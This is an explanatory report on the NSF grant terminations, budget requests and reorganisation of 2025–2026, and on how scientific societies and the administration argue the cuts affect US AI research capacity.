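# Scientific societies and university researchers on NSF cuts and US AI research capacity

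## The National Science Foundation, the AI Action Plan and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the United States government agency that funds research and science education in nearly every field outside medicine, mostly at universities. Congress founded it in 1950 and in recent years has given it about $9 billion a year. In 2025 the agency cancelled close to 2,000 grants, its director resigned, and President Donald Trump's administration proposed cutting its budget by 57%. That July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (the AI Action Plan), which called for more AI research of several kinds and gave NSF a part in it. Scientific societies and many university researchers argue that the cuts work against the plan, while the administration argues that a smaller, reorganised NSF can serve it. Congress, which decides the budget,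 refused most of the proposed cut.

### How NSF money reaches AI research

NSF funds other people's research, which it selects through a process called merit review. It publishes calls for proposals, and a professor who wants to study, say, why image classifiers fail on altered pictures submits a proposal with a budget. An NSF programme officer, often a scientist on loan from a university (a "rotator"), sends the proposal to outside experts, who judge its intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", meaning its benefit to society. The programme officer weighs their reviews and recommends which proposals to fund.

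Zhang (2025) explained in *NSF Director Resigns Amid Mass Grant Cuts, Looming Layoffs* that the goals of the broader-impacts criterion are fixed in statute, and that one of them is to bring more women and members of under-represented groups into science. Applicants who promised to recruit such people were addressing a criterion that NSF had asked them to address, but in 2025 they could lose their grants because of those promises.

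A successful proposal brings the university a grant, usually for several years. Some of the money goes to equipment and travel, but much of it pays doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, and professors over the summer, when many universities pay professors no salary. The number of doctoral students a group can take on therefore depends largely on its professor's grants.

NSF divides its budget among directorates, each covering a field or mission. The main one funding AI is Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), which had $989 million in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The report also singles out computer science as a field where universities rely heavily on NSF. Other directorates fund AI work too, and NSF has launched 27 national AI institutes.

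NSF awards the Graduate Research Fellowship directly to the student, who can take it to any eligible American university. It provides three years of support, so a fellow can choose a supervisor who has no grant money to fund them.

### Requests, appropriations and spending

Each year the president sends Congress a nonbinding budget request. The House and Senate appropriations committees write their own bills, and the two chambers agree on a text. Once the president signs it, it becomes an appropriation, which is money the agency may commit in that fiscal year. The fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year. If Congress is late, it passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies, usually near their previous level.

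Advocates for NSF often cite the much larger sum that Congress has authorised for the agency. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $17.8 billion for fiscal 2026, nearly twice what NSF was getting, but an authorisation only permits Congress to appropriate money and does not supply any. Even appropriated money is not guaranteed to be spent. In March 2025 Trump cancelled $234 million that Congress had granted NSF for large research facilities because, according to the Congressional Research Service, he believed Congress had improperly labelled it as emergency funding.

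### The research aims of the AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Most of it concerns regulation, data centres, exports and security, but several sections in the first part cover research.

In the section on AI-enabled science, the White House calls for investment by NSF and other agencies in automated laboratories that scientists can operate remotely, in fields from materials science to neuroscience. It also favours long-term agreements with focused research organisations, independent teams built around a single scientific goal. It wants minimum quality standards for scientific data used to train AI. NSF and the Department of Energy are to set up secure computing environments where researchers can use restricted federal data, and NSF's trial of a National Secure Data Service is to get an online portal. On the science of AI, the White House says briefly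 and in general terms that the government should prioritise theoretical, computational and experimental work that might produce new approaches to AI.

The plan devotes a section to interpretability (working out why a model produces the output it does), control and robustness. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, is to lead a programme on them with NSF as a partner, and NSF is to help organise a hackathon in which academics look for flaws in AI systems. NSF and the Department of Energy are also to invest in testbeds for new systems. For academics who cannot afford large-scale computing, the plan backs the National AI Research Resource, an NSF-led pilot that gives researchers computing time, models and data, partly donated by companies, and recommends a "lean and sustainable" operation to carry the pilot forward. NSF and other agencies are also to make AI skills a core aim of their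 education and workforce funding.

The AI Action Plan came with no money for the actions it recommends. An agency can carry them out only with funds that Congress appropriates or that it takes from other work. NSF also lost the leading role in AI for science. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026), a critical history by a long-time advocate for the agency, points out that a later executive order, the Genesis Mission, put the Department of Energy at the centre of that effort.

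When the administration published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, NSF had already terminated more than 1,700 grants, its director had been gone for three months, and the first request for a 57% cut had been public since 30 May. The common charge that the administration announced a research programme and then cut the agency meant to carry it out therefore does not apply to those decisions. But the administration did not reverse them after publishing the plan, and it drew up its second request in 2026, when the plan was already in place.

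### Dismissals, terminations and a resignation

NSF cut staff first, dismissing 168 people, about a tenth of its workforce, on 18 February 2025. It reinstated roughly half of them in early March, after a federal judge found the government-wide instruction behind such dismissals unlawful.

In January, NSF had begun checking its active grants against Trump's executive orders. On Zhang's account, the review seems to have turned into terminations when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk, arrived at the agency. NSF announced the first batch on Friday 18 April. DOGE counted 402 "wasteful DEI grants" (diversity, equity and inclusion) worth $233 million, but did not say how much of that the universities had already spent, as IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs, targeting bird feeder research* (2025) noted. By late May the number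 of terminated grants had passed 1,700, according to Zhang's *Researchers Scramble Following NSF Grant Cuts* (2025).

NSF gave two main reasons for ending the grants. It would no longer fund projects that favoured or excluded people by protected characteristics such as race or sex, or anti-misinformation research that "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans. In its legal wording, the grants no longer "effectuated" its priorities. It said it would not consider appeals.

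Several of the cancelled projects concerned AI. IBJ described a computer scientist studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, and others helping people to detect AI-generated deepfakes. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a project on AI literacy that aimed to correct misconceptions about the technology. These cancellations fit poorly with the administration's own aims. Its education department was promoting AI literacy at the time, and three months later the AI Action Plan recommended work on standards for detecting deepfakes used as evidence in court. Several researchers suspected that their projects were cancelled because of certain words in the abstracts. NSF denied keeping a list of words to avoid.

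Sethuraman Panchanathan, a computer scientist who had directed NSF since 2020, resigned on 24 April, six days after the first batch and 16 months before the end of his term. The only reason he gave in his public statement, printed in full in AIwire's *NSF Director Announces Immediate Resignation* (2025), was that he had done all he could "to advance the critical mission of the agency" and thought it was time for new leadership. He warned against losing the country's competitive edge but did not mention grants, the budget or layoffs. In a separate message to staff, he also called for "a thoughtful approach to efficiencies and investments", a line that Nextgov/FCW's *NSF director resigns* (2025) reported was not in the public version.

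Zhang thought the staff message seemed to allude to the cuts, and cited a report in *Science* that the White House was about to propose a 55% budget cut and that DOGE had asked Panchanathan for a plan to lay off half the staff. The timing makes it likely that the cuts and his departure were connected, but Panchanathan did not say so. Brian Stone, the chief of staff, took over the director's duties.

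### How widely the terminations fell

The fullest public count comes from Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks cancelled federal grants through official records, freedom-of-information requests and reports from researchers. A student analysis of its data, *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution* (Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami, 2025), counted 1,986 NSF terminations, more than 1,400 of them in May 2025. The STEM Education directorate lost 813 grants, 41% of the total, and the social science directorate lost about 315. The directorates for research in the natural sciences, engineering, computing and technology lost 849 between them.

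A keyword search by Tarar and colleagues classified 68% of all terminated grants as related to diversity, compared with 57% of terminated computing grants. The first wave of cuts still affected computing researchers early. Computer and Network Systems was among the five divisions with the most cancellations on the crowdsourced list that Zhang consulted in April. The student analysis does not identify AI grants, so it cannot show how many of the 1,986 grants concerned AI.

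A much milder account of the terminations has also circulated, originating in *Guest Post from Peter Brass, Former NSF Theory Director* (Brass, 2026), on the blog *Computational Complexity*. Brass wrote that the cancellations had a very small impact outside the education and social science directorates, affecting about 2% of awards, "perhaps 1/3" of which NSF had restored. Brass had left the agency by then, called the post a personal interpretation and gave no data.

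Brass's figure is about right for the fields it covers but too low for NSF as a whole, judging by a rough check against the Grant Witness numbers. Tarar and colleagues worked with about 90,000 award records from 2018 to 2025, or some 11,000 new awards a year. If an award runs for three or four years, between 34,000 and 45,000 are active at any time, and the 1,986 terminations would be 4% to 6% of them. If four-fifths of awards lie outside education and social science, the 849 terminations in those other fields would be between 2% and 3% of the active awards there.

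The claim that a third of the grants were restored is harder to test, because the student analysis does not count restorations. A court order makes it plausible. At the end of July 2025 NSF suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, and in August a federal judge ordered it to restore them. The Grant Witness data probably include these grants, since California accounts for 477 of the cancellations and more than half of those have no diversity keyword. If so, the order covered a number of grants equal to about a third of the 849.

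The order came in *Thakur v. Trump*, a suit by University of California researchers. The judge in that case had already told NSF in June to reinstate terminated grants. Sixteen states also sued in May 2025, but in August a judge in New York declined to restore their universities' grants during the case, partly because claims for money from the government belong in a different court. The American Educational Research Association joined other scientific and higher-education organisations in a separate suit, which was still in progress in July 2026, according to AERA (2026).

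Terminations then almost stopped until the spring of 2026. In April NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, alleging that the researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026), written for Grant Witness, reported that NSF had terminated two of the 18 grants in 2025 and restored them under the *Thakur* order. Suspensions do not appear in public grant records, and NSF had not updated its own list of terminations since June 2025, so any current count may be too low.

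### Reorganisation and two budget requests

In May 2025 NSF announced that it would abolish all 37 of its divisions, the layer between the directorates and the grant programmes. Division directors had normally given final scientific approval to awards, so the change also affected merit review. A court order on government layoffs temporarily delayed part of it. The agency also lost its purpose-built headquarters, in what House Science Committee Democrats (2026) called a "sudden eviction".

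Widder estimated that about a third of NSF's staff had left between January 2025 and September 2026. Brass reported that NSF had hired nobody under the current administration and was not replacing rotators when their terms ended, so the remaining programme officers were running programmes in fields where they had no contacts. For AI researchers, this is a separate problem from the budget, because a proposal still needs someone at NSF who knows whom to ask about it.

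The first budget request, dated 30 May 2025, sought $3.9 billion for fiscal 2026, down from $9.06 billion the year before. It would have cut the computing directorate by 65%, to $346 million, while slightly raising NSF's agency-wide total for AI. Congress instead enacted $8.75 billion in January 2026, a cut of about 3%. In April 2026 the White House asked for nearly the same reduction again. It requested $4.8 billion for fiscal 2027, but Brass pointed out that $0.9 billion of this was for an Antarctic research ship, which left about $3.9 billion for everything else. The computing directorate would again fall to about $0.3 billion, and the social science directorate would close.

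| | Total for NSF | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, enacted | $9.06 billion | Congressional Research Service |
| Fiscal 2026, request | $3.90 billion | Congressional Research Service |
| Fiscal 2026, Senate committee bill | $9.00 billion | Congressional Research Service |
| Fiscal 2026, House committee bill | $7.00 billion | Congressional Research Service |
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | $8.75 billion | Widder |
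| Fiscal 2027, request | $4.8 billion ($3.9 billion without the ship) | Brass |

Brass also wrote that the proposed 60% cut was in effect during the months of stopgap funding, because continuing resolutions follow the president's request. That is legally wrong, since the resolution Trump signed on 12 November 2025 funded NSF at the fiscal 2025 level, according to the Congressional Research Service. NSF may still have distributed money slowly then, but the resolution did not require it to.

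### An empty board and a stalled nomination

In April 2026 the White House also fired every member of the National Science Board, the body of outside scientists and engineers that sets NSF's policies and advises the president and Congress. Until 2012 its members needed Senate confirmation. Widder argues that ending this requirement made the mass dismissal possible. Widder also found that the seats were still empty in September.

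The director's post stayed vacant too. On 2 March 2026 Trump formally nominated Jim O'Neill, an investor and former deputy health secretary who had also been acting head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). O'Neill would have been the first director who was neither a scientist nor an engineer. The American Institute of Physics reported in *The Week of Nov 16, 2026* (2026) that the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions had scheduled a vote for 18 November without first holding the customary hearing, although several science organisations had asked for one.

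Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the Senate HELP Committee, refused to support O'Neill, and the vote planned for that day never took place. *Senate Committee Cancels Vote on NSF Director* (Knott, 2026) reports that the senators called it off. The committee's own record, *Nominations* (2026), is consistent with this, since it has O'Neill on the agenda and shows no vote for or against. But the record is weak evidence on its own, because it lists no outcome for any nominee and still includes one whom the White House had withdrawn the night before. The health news site STAT nevertheless reported that the committee had "rejected" O'Neill, and Political Wire's *Bill Cassidy Cancels Vote On Trump Nominee* (2026) repeated that sentence under a headline that contradicts it.

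Cassidy told the meeting that O'Neill, as acting CDC director, "did not do enough to stand up for science" against Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Cassidy's quoted remarks do not mention NSF's budget or grants. The nomination was still formally pending, but Cassidy was leaving Congress at the end of the year and Democrats were due to take control of the Senate in January. Stone, who had been doing the director's job since Panchanathan left, had already announced plans to retire in early December.

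## The case that the cuts weaken American AI research

Most of the organised opposition to the cuts has come from bodies whose members receive NSF money. The Association of American Universities (AAU) represents 71 research universities, which it says win most competitively awarded federal research money. The Computing Research Association (CRA), whose members include university computing departments, held a conference on AI teaching in July 2025 that NSF helped to fund. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes the journal *Science*, represents scientists in every field, many of whom depend on federal grants. These groups know better than most what the grants pay for, but they also have a reason to expect the worst from losing them, and much of what they published in 2025 was prediction.

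A few of NSF's supporters had less at stake. In AAU's *Letter from National Security Leaders to Administration and Congressional Leadership*, former defence secretary Chuck Hagel, former acting secretary Chris Miller and others asked for at least $16 billion for NSF in fiscal 2025, far more than it received.

### Warnings about science and warnings about AI

The starkest warnings were about science in general. Zimmer, Broad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that when the administration outlined its first budget request in May 2025, Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS, said that enacting it would be "catastrophic" and the country would lose the global race in research and development. Two days earlier, he had told senators that young researchers were wondering whether to leave science. But his *Written Testimony of Dr. Sudip S. Parikh* (2025) is mostly about medical research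 and does not mention AI.

After the full request appeared, AAU wrote that a 56% cut to NSF would mean "immediately ceding the race in AI" and other fields to China and other competitors. It did not explain why this would happen immediately, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the critics' case, in which the harm from lost research and students takes years to appear. Companies build the leading AI models, and a cut to university grants would not stop them.

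Many critics held Trump to his own stated aims. In March 2025 he wrote to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, that the United States must be the "unrivaled world leader" in critical and emerging technologies. On 3 May six former NSF directors and seven former chairs of the National Science Board quoted those words to Congress. They argued that the proposed budget would "decimate the research workforce" and asked Congress to roughly double NSF's funding over the next few years. All 22 sitting members of the board also appealed to Trump's aims that month, in NSF's *Winning the race for the future with the National Science Foundation*, although they agreed with the administration that research funding had become too slow and unwieldy.

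### How public money paid for reinforcement learning

Critics of the cuts trace today's AI to decades of research that public agencies funded when no company had a reason to. They conclude that cutting NSF now would deprive the country of ideas that industry will want in twenty or thirty years.

Dean Chang, chief innovation officer at the University of Maryland, said at an event held by Democratic senators in May 2025 that without NSF there would be no ChatGPT and no Nvidia chips to run it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Van Hollen and National Leaders in Science, Education, Industry Condemn Devastating Impacts*. That is true only if nobody else would have funded the same work, and Chang offered no evidence of that. AAU and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities made a weaker claim in a joint letter to Congress, writing that AI "can trace a line" to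 NSF's support for cognitive science and the mathematics of neural networks.

Reinforcement learning is a well-documented example. A program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. In supervised learning, the method most researchers preferred in the 1970s, people must supply the correct answer to every training example. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, so it can work where nobody knows the right answer or can write it down.

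Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Richard Sutton for their work on reinforcement learning, described its history in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* in Communications of the ACM. The first funding came from the Air Force's office for basic research, which in 1977 began paying a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to examine an unorthodox theory by the Air Force scientist A. H. Klopf. Klopf thought living things try to maximise something like pleasure, while most physiologists believed they try to stay in balance. Barto joined the group as a postdoctoral researcher and Sutton as a graduate student with a degree in psychology. The Air Force required only an annual report and a final report.

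NSF grants came later and helped support the students. In his 1984 thesis, Sutton developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects its forecast of future reward at every step, using its next forecast, without waiting for the final result. In his 1986 thesis, Charles Anderson combined reinforcement learning with multilayer neural networks, as many modern systems do. Other researchers rarely cited the group's papers at first.

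Several NSF programmes, from cognitive science to robotics, continued to fund Barto. NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* links this work to the training of ChatGPT and other chatbots, whose developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people judge a model's answers, and the developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer.

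This history makes it plausible that no company would have paid for the early work, which promised no product and took decades to find a large use. It is weaker evidence for the importance of NSF in particular, because the Air Force was the first to risk funding the work. Public agencies also did not reliably recognise the idea's value. Barto recalled in Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) that he sometimes could get no funding because his work was out of step with the field.

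Barto called the case "a convincing demonstration" that basic research drives technological progress, but he was describing a project already known to have succeeded. Estimating how much a 57% cut would harm AI research also requires knowing how many NSF projects lead nowhere, and whether reviewers with less money would reject those or projects like Barto's. The critics do not try to estimate either. Reviewers who can fund only a few proposals may prefer safe projects to unusual ones, but that is a guess, and the history of reinforcement learning does not show whether it is right.

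### What companies and charities would pay for

CRA's main evidence that NSF is irreplaceable is the agency's share of funding for fundamental computing research. CRA's *NSF Budget Cuts Would Put the Future of U.S. Innovation and Security*, from early 2025, says that NSF funds "nearly 80 percent" of this research at American institutions. CRA's *Cuts to NSF and CISE Directorate Jeopardize American Leadership in Computing*, written when NSF dismissed a tenth of its staff that February, says that the computing directorate alone funds that share of the research at universities.

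CRA gave no source for either version. The number is most likely NSF's share of *federal* spending on basic computing research at universities, which would leave out funding from companies, states and the universities themselves. It covers all of computing, with no separate figure for AI, and excludes research done inside companies.

It also overstates a typical department's loss if readers take it as a share of the department's income. In Communications of the ACM's *Universities Take Strategic Steps in the Face of Uncertain Funding*, Thomas Conte, associate dean for research at Georgia Tech's College of Computing, estimated that the federal changes announced by early 2025 put up to a quarter of the college's funding at risk. The college had spent $41 million on research in the previous year.

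The better argument is about which research companies choose to fund. At the senators' event, Arati Prabhakar, who preceded Kratsios at the White House science office and has also worked as a venture capitalist, said that corporations pay for research they can see leading to products and profits, not for work that "evolves across many labs over many years" and becomes a foundation for whole industries. Kritika Agarwal of AAU points to another difference in *Proposed Budget Would Gut U.S. Science Funding, Analysis Finds*, writing that federally funded researchers can work in the open, so others can easily get their data and results.

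France Córdova, who directed NSF from 2014 to 2020, said at the same event that industry and philanthropy "cannot replace government funding". She now leads the Science Philanthropy Alliance, so she was well placed to judge, but the committee's account of her remarks includes no figures. The National Science Board reported that business leaders had been "blunt" that they would not make up for drastic federal cuts. This is useful evidence of what companies intend, because they could easily have promised more.

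Sethuraman Panchanathan saw more room for private money. In July 2025, in his first public talk after resigning as NSF director, he told computer scientists to "co-create with industry's playbook", according to CRA's *Computing Research News* (2025). Industry spends close to $250 billion a year on research and development, he said, while the federal government spends about $88 billion. He cited NSF's AI institutes, where other agencies and industry partners had supplied more than $240 million of the $540 million total. NSF still supplied the largest share, and Panchanathan did not say how much of the $240 million came from companies.

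It is hard to argue that companies neglect basic research in AI, since Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. Critics of the cuts can fairly reply that companies drop or conceal such work when it no longer serves their interests, and that some questions are not profitable for anyone to study. But to show that private funders would leave a gap in AI, they would need to name the research that would stop, which the CRA statements do not do.

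### Students now, researchers later

The argument about training is that the cuts will leave companies with fewer researchers to hire, but only after several years. A doctoral student on a grant learns to do research, graduates after five or six years, and often joins a company, so losing a grant in 2025 would reduce the number of candidates around 2030. An NSF employee described this supply of "young talent into big tech and startups" in Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025), and Córdova said industry representatives often told her that training was arguably the most important thing NSF paid for.

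Ananth Kalyanaraman, who directs an AI institute for agriculture at Washington State University, made the same point about AI. He told the senators' event that without NSF money, the country would fall behind in producing "AI ready graduates". His institute's main grant comes from the Department of Agriculture, so he was not simply defending it from the NSF cuts.

The heads of several computing departments described quite different early effects to *Communications of the ACM*. Nancy Amato's department at the University of Illinois had more than 300 students, mainly doctoral, in federally funded research posts, and she feared "catastrophic" results if that money fell sharply. But Illinois had not reduced admissions, because it had made most of its offers before the changes. The University of Washington had put doctoral applicants on a waiting list because it was not sure it could support them.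 At Caltech, Chris Umans saw about as many admissions as the year before, and more job offers to professors than usual.

These interviews took place before the effects of the cuts were clear, and the four universities are among the strongest in computing. Departments with less money of their own may have had a harder time. Brass, the former NSF programme director, raised a broader problem with the second budget request, under which NSF expected to fund 7% of research proposals, down from 18%. At that rate, a new professor would find it risky to promise a student five years of support.

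The Coalition for National Science Funding, an alliance of universities, societies and businesses, stressed another projection in that request, that the number of people NSF directly supports would fall from over 305,000 in fiscal 2025 to around 94,000 in fiscal 2027. These figures cover every field and include schoolteachers and their pupils, so the drop is not a forecast of lost AI researchers.

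The harm to companies from a cut would depend on what happens to the students who lose NSF funding. Some would find other funding, and others might go straight to an AI company. Those who joined companies would contribute to American AI work sooner, but universities would lose them as researchers and future teachers. None of the critics' statements includes an estimate of how many would take each path.

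### Why sparing AI might not protect it

The first budget request spared AI at NSF but cut the rest of computing research. In *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful' Blunder on AI* (30 May 2025), Kat Duffy and Sebastian Elbaum of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that this was self-defeating. Elbaum is also a computer scientist at the University of Virginia. The article mistakenly attributes the NSF cut to the tax and spending bill that the House had just passed, rather than the president's budget request, but the argument does not depend on that.

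Duffy and Elbaum argued first that AI depends on computing research that is not labeled AI. Developers train a large model by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which relies on distributed computing and networking. They also need tools from data management, programming languages and software engineering. Duffy and Elbaum's second argument was that a model can speed up work in chemistry or geoscience only if there are chemists and geoscientists with problems and data to give it. They compared the policy to buying a supercomputer and failing to "give it meaningful problems to solve". This second argument bears directly on the AI Action Plan, published two months later, which strongly emphasized AI-enabled science.

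AAU and its partner association had heard that NSF would concentrate on five fields, including AI and quantum science, and worried that NSF could miss discoveries nobody can predict. They cited a method for copying DNA that is now standard in medicine and forensics. It came from NSF-funded research on bacteria in Yellowstone's hot springs, which was meant only to find out how life survives at high temperatures.

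In a May 2026 letter published by CRA (2026), 38 organisations asked Congress to reject the closure of NSF's social science directorate. They included AAAS, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and many societies in mathematics, physics and biology, and they noted that their own fields get most of their NSF money from other parts of the agency. They supported prioritising AI but thought that closing the directorate "undermines these very goals", because problems such as AI's effects on society are partly about human behaviour.

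The signatories gave no example of social science that had improved an AI system. Barto's history contains a good one, tracing the basic ideas of reinforcement learning to psychologists' theories of how animals learn. This example shows that AI has drawn on other fields, but not how much a cut of a given size to each field would harm AI research. NSF's AI total also spans several directorates, so protecting it would protect some of the neighbouring work.

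The second request made the argument less necessary because it proposed cutting AI at NSF too. *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reported proposed cuts of 32% to AI, 63% to the computing directorate, 67% to mathematics and physical sciences, and 75% to engineering. In *White House Once Again Proposes Massive Cuts to Scientific Research and Education*, Agarwal stressed that even the administration's priority fields would lose money.

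Some critics read the budget differently. Research!America, a medical research alliance, conceded in *President's 2027 Budget Request Woefully Inadequate for Medical Research, Innovation* that the request would "bolster funding for AI", but objected to what the rest of science would lose. Alessandra Zimmermann, who follows science budgets for AAAS, said in Scientific American's *Trump administration proposes massive budget cuts to science* that the administration planned to spend more on applied AI research at the defence and energy departments while cutting basic AI research at NSF, which likely explains the different readings. If so, the dispute is largely about which kind of AI research the government should fund and who should do it.

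### Statements of 2026 on the budget, the board and political review

In January 2026 seven computing organisations thanked Congress for protecting research money at NSF and other agencies, in a letter that CASC (2026), a coalition of university computing centres, posted. In April AAU asked Congress to reject the second request, as it had rejected the first, and called NSF-funded breakthroughs the foundation of new industries including AI. The Science Coalition (2026), a group of research universities, warned that the cuts would "undermine U.S. leadership" in AI and other emerging fields. By then the government had a detailed programme for AI research, the AI Action Plan, but neither AAU in this statement nor the 38 organisations in their May letter cited it, and they still argued from the broader promise of American leadership.

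The protests against the firing of the National Science Board had little to do with AI. The Science Coalition warned of a "significant disadvantage" for the country, and the president of the Association of American Universities was "deeply troubled", according to Fox 26 Houston's *Trump dismisses some, if not all, of National Science Board*. About 1,500 members and supporters of the National Academies, including 37 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter calling the firing an attack on the country's ability to do basic and applied research.

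Four NSF employees, speaking anonymously, told Scientific American that the agency had largely held back funding in 2026, except for research on AI, quantum computing and related technologies, which it seemed to favour. Their account, in the magazine's report of that letter (*National Academies experts denounce Trump's NSF board purge*), included no numbers. If they were right, AI researchers were better off that spring than most of their colleagues, and any harm to AI would have to come mainly through cuts to neighbouring fields.

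On 29 May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed a rule that would require a senior political appointee to approve every discretionary federal grant before an agency issued it. Scientific reviewers would only advise. In CASC's *Computing, Data Science, and Engineering Organizations Urge OMB to Withdraw Proposed Rule* (2026), seven computing societies objected to what they called "ideological filters" on scientific merit. They also feared legal uncertainty for researchers who study algorithmic fairness and ways to reduce bias in AI systems.

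The societies also objected that researchers would need advance approval for conference and publication costs. This could matter a great deal in AI, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences, often within months of finishing it. The societies wrote that the rule would force researchers to fix their conference and publication plans "before the science has unfolded". They filed their comments by the government's 13 July deadline.

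## The administration's case for a smaller, reorganised NSF

*Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), a report to the president dated 21 July, contains the administration's fullest argument for changing how the government funds science. Kratsios presented it as a successor to Vannevar Bush's 1945 report, which led to NSF's creation, and testified to the House science committee on 22 July. He and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, also sent agencies a memorandum on their fiscal 2028 budgets. Agencies had 90 days to submit implementation plans, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age" Report* (2026).

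Kratsios argues mainly for spending research money differently. He doesn't call for a smaller research budget in his summary of recommendations, and he writes that federally funded science still brings taxpayers a high return. His evidence that more money has bought less progress comes closest to a case for cuts. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and a billion dollars of drug research yields about one-eightieth as many new drugs as in 1950. Kratsios blames institutions for this decline. He rejects the explanation that the easy discoveries have run out, noting that physicists and surgeons wrongly believed the same thing in the nineteenth century.

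Even if he is right about the cause, the evidence does not favour a smaller budget. If each advance now takes more researchers, cutting their funding by more than half would lead to fewer advances, unless the reforms raised productivity enough to make up the difference.

### Putting AI and quantum research first

The White House's budget requests are based on the idea that a shrinking NSF should protect the fields that matter most to the country. Kratsios complains that federal agencies distribute about $200 billion a year for research and development without a systematic way to find out where it would do the most good. He thinks they largely repeat the previous year's choices.

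Under the fiscal 2027 request, NSF would spend $655.2 million on AI and $231.2 million on quantum information science, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's briefing paper for the July hearing. Both amounts are below the 2025 level. AI's share of NSF's budget would still rise from about 11% to about 17%, so the White House prioritised AI only by proposing to cut it less than most other fields.

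Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, praised the administration for refocusing research on excellence and results, according to Li (2026), in *美呼吁对“僵化”的科学体系进行重大改革*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Babin is the clearest defender of the changes outside the administration, but his reported remarks support the direction of policy without addressing the size of the cuts.

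Panchanathan told Congress in 2021, when he was NSF's director, that the agency was funding only half of the proposals that deserved funding. If that is still true, NSF would reject about four in five deserving proposals under the second request, which would lower the success rate from 18% to 7%.

The July memorandum also fits badly with the April budget request. Kratsios and Vought told agencies to favour foundational research in the physical sciences, engineering, mathematics and computer science, because AI and other priority technologies depend on it. Duffy and Elbaum had made much the same argument against the first budget request. Yet the White House's April request had asked Congress to cut NSF's spending on mathematics, physical sciences and engineering more deeply than the agency's budget as a whole. The memorandum covers a later year and its priorities apply "within budget guidance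 levels", so agencies could follow it by dividing a small budget differently.

### Cautious reviewers and new ways to choose projects

Kratsios is more persuasive on how agencies choose projects. He writes that reviewers of the same medical research proposal often contradict one another, and that panels looking for consensus tend to fund ideas nobody dislikes. An agency may have to answer to Congress for a failed experiment but faces no penalty for rejecting a breakthrough.

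Most of his evidence comes from medicine, but Barto's trouble getting money for reinforcement learning offers some support from AI. Some opponents of the cuts, including the National Science Board before Trump fired its members, also wanted to reform the funding system.

One remedy is the "golden ticket", which lets a reviewer champion a proposal they think is brilliant even if the other reviewers' doubts would normally leave it scoring too low for funding. A private Danish foundation has tried this while hiding applicants' career histories from reviewers. NSF has begun a pilot in its Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which helps turn research into products. Kratsios gives no figures on how projects funded this way turned out, but he wants agencies to run randomised trials that would produce such data.

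In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) promised the research community on 10 September that there would be more golden tickets, while calling merit review "the gold standard". He also promised more awards of five years or longer, which are meant to let researchers pursue questions that may produce nothing publishable for years. NSF had included the option of these longer awards in over $1.5 billion of funding opportunities released in August.

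The main evidence for long awards concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that gives researchers about $10 million over seven years and asks for little reporting. According to Kratsios, these researchers produced high-impact papers at nearly double the rate of similarly accomplished scientists with federal grants. But a standard federal medical grant pays about $250,000 a year, so the charity's researchers probably had much more money as well as more freedom. Kratsios and Vought also want agencies to commit the full cost of long awards in the first year. Researchers would then not have to worry about renewal, but an agency that pays for five years at once can start fewer projects with the same budget.

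Stone plans more short grants for early or urgent ideas, with applications of only a few pages. They build on two existing NSF schemes, EAGER for risky exploratory work and RAPID for work that cannot wait. Kratsios says that NSF underuses its fast schemes and often runs them late, and the memorandum sets a target of less than a month for a decision. Faster grants could suit AI research, where a question may be out of date before a six-to-nine-month review ends.

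The proposed budget would worsen the problem with peer review. Kratsios warns that when an agency can fund only one proposal in ten, "the noise begins to drown out the signal". Under the second request, NSF would fund fewer than one in ten.

Kratsios's reforms also depend on staff. He wants programme officers to have more discretion and their job to become one of the most sought-after in science, but Widder estimates that about a third of NSF's staff had left by September 2026. Li reports that Neal Lane, President Bill Clinton's science adviser, told *Science* that the administration had lost the chance of real reform because of its earlier policies. Lane expected officials to use the report to justify further cuts in budgets and staff.

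### Political approval of grants

Kratsios argues that politics had already entered merit review. He writes that grants focusing on diversity, equity and inclusion rose from a fraction of a percent of new NSF awards in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2024. NSF makes about 11,000 awards a year, so that share would be at least 2,700 grants in 2024 alone, more than the total it terminated after checking its active awards for such projects. His figure therefore probably includes many grants in which diversity was a minor part, as the law on broader impacts encouraged.

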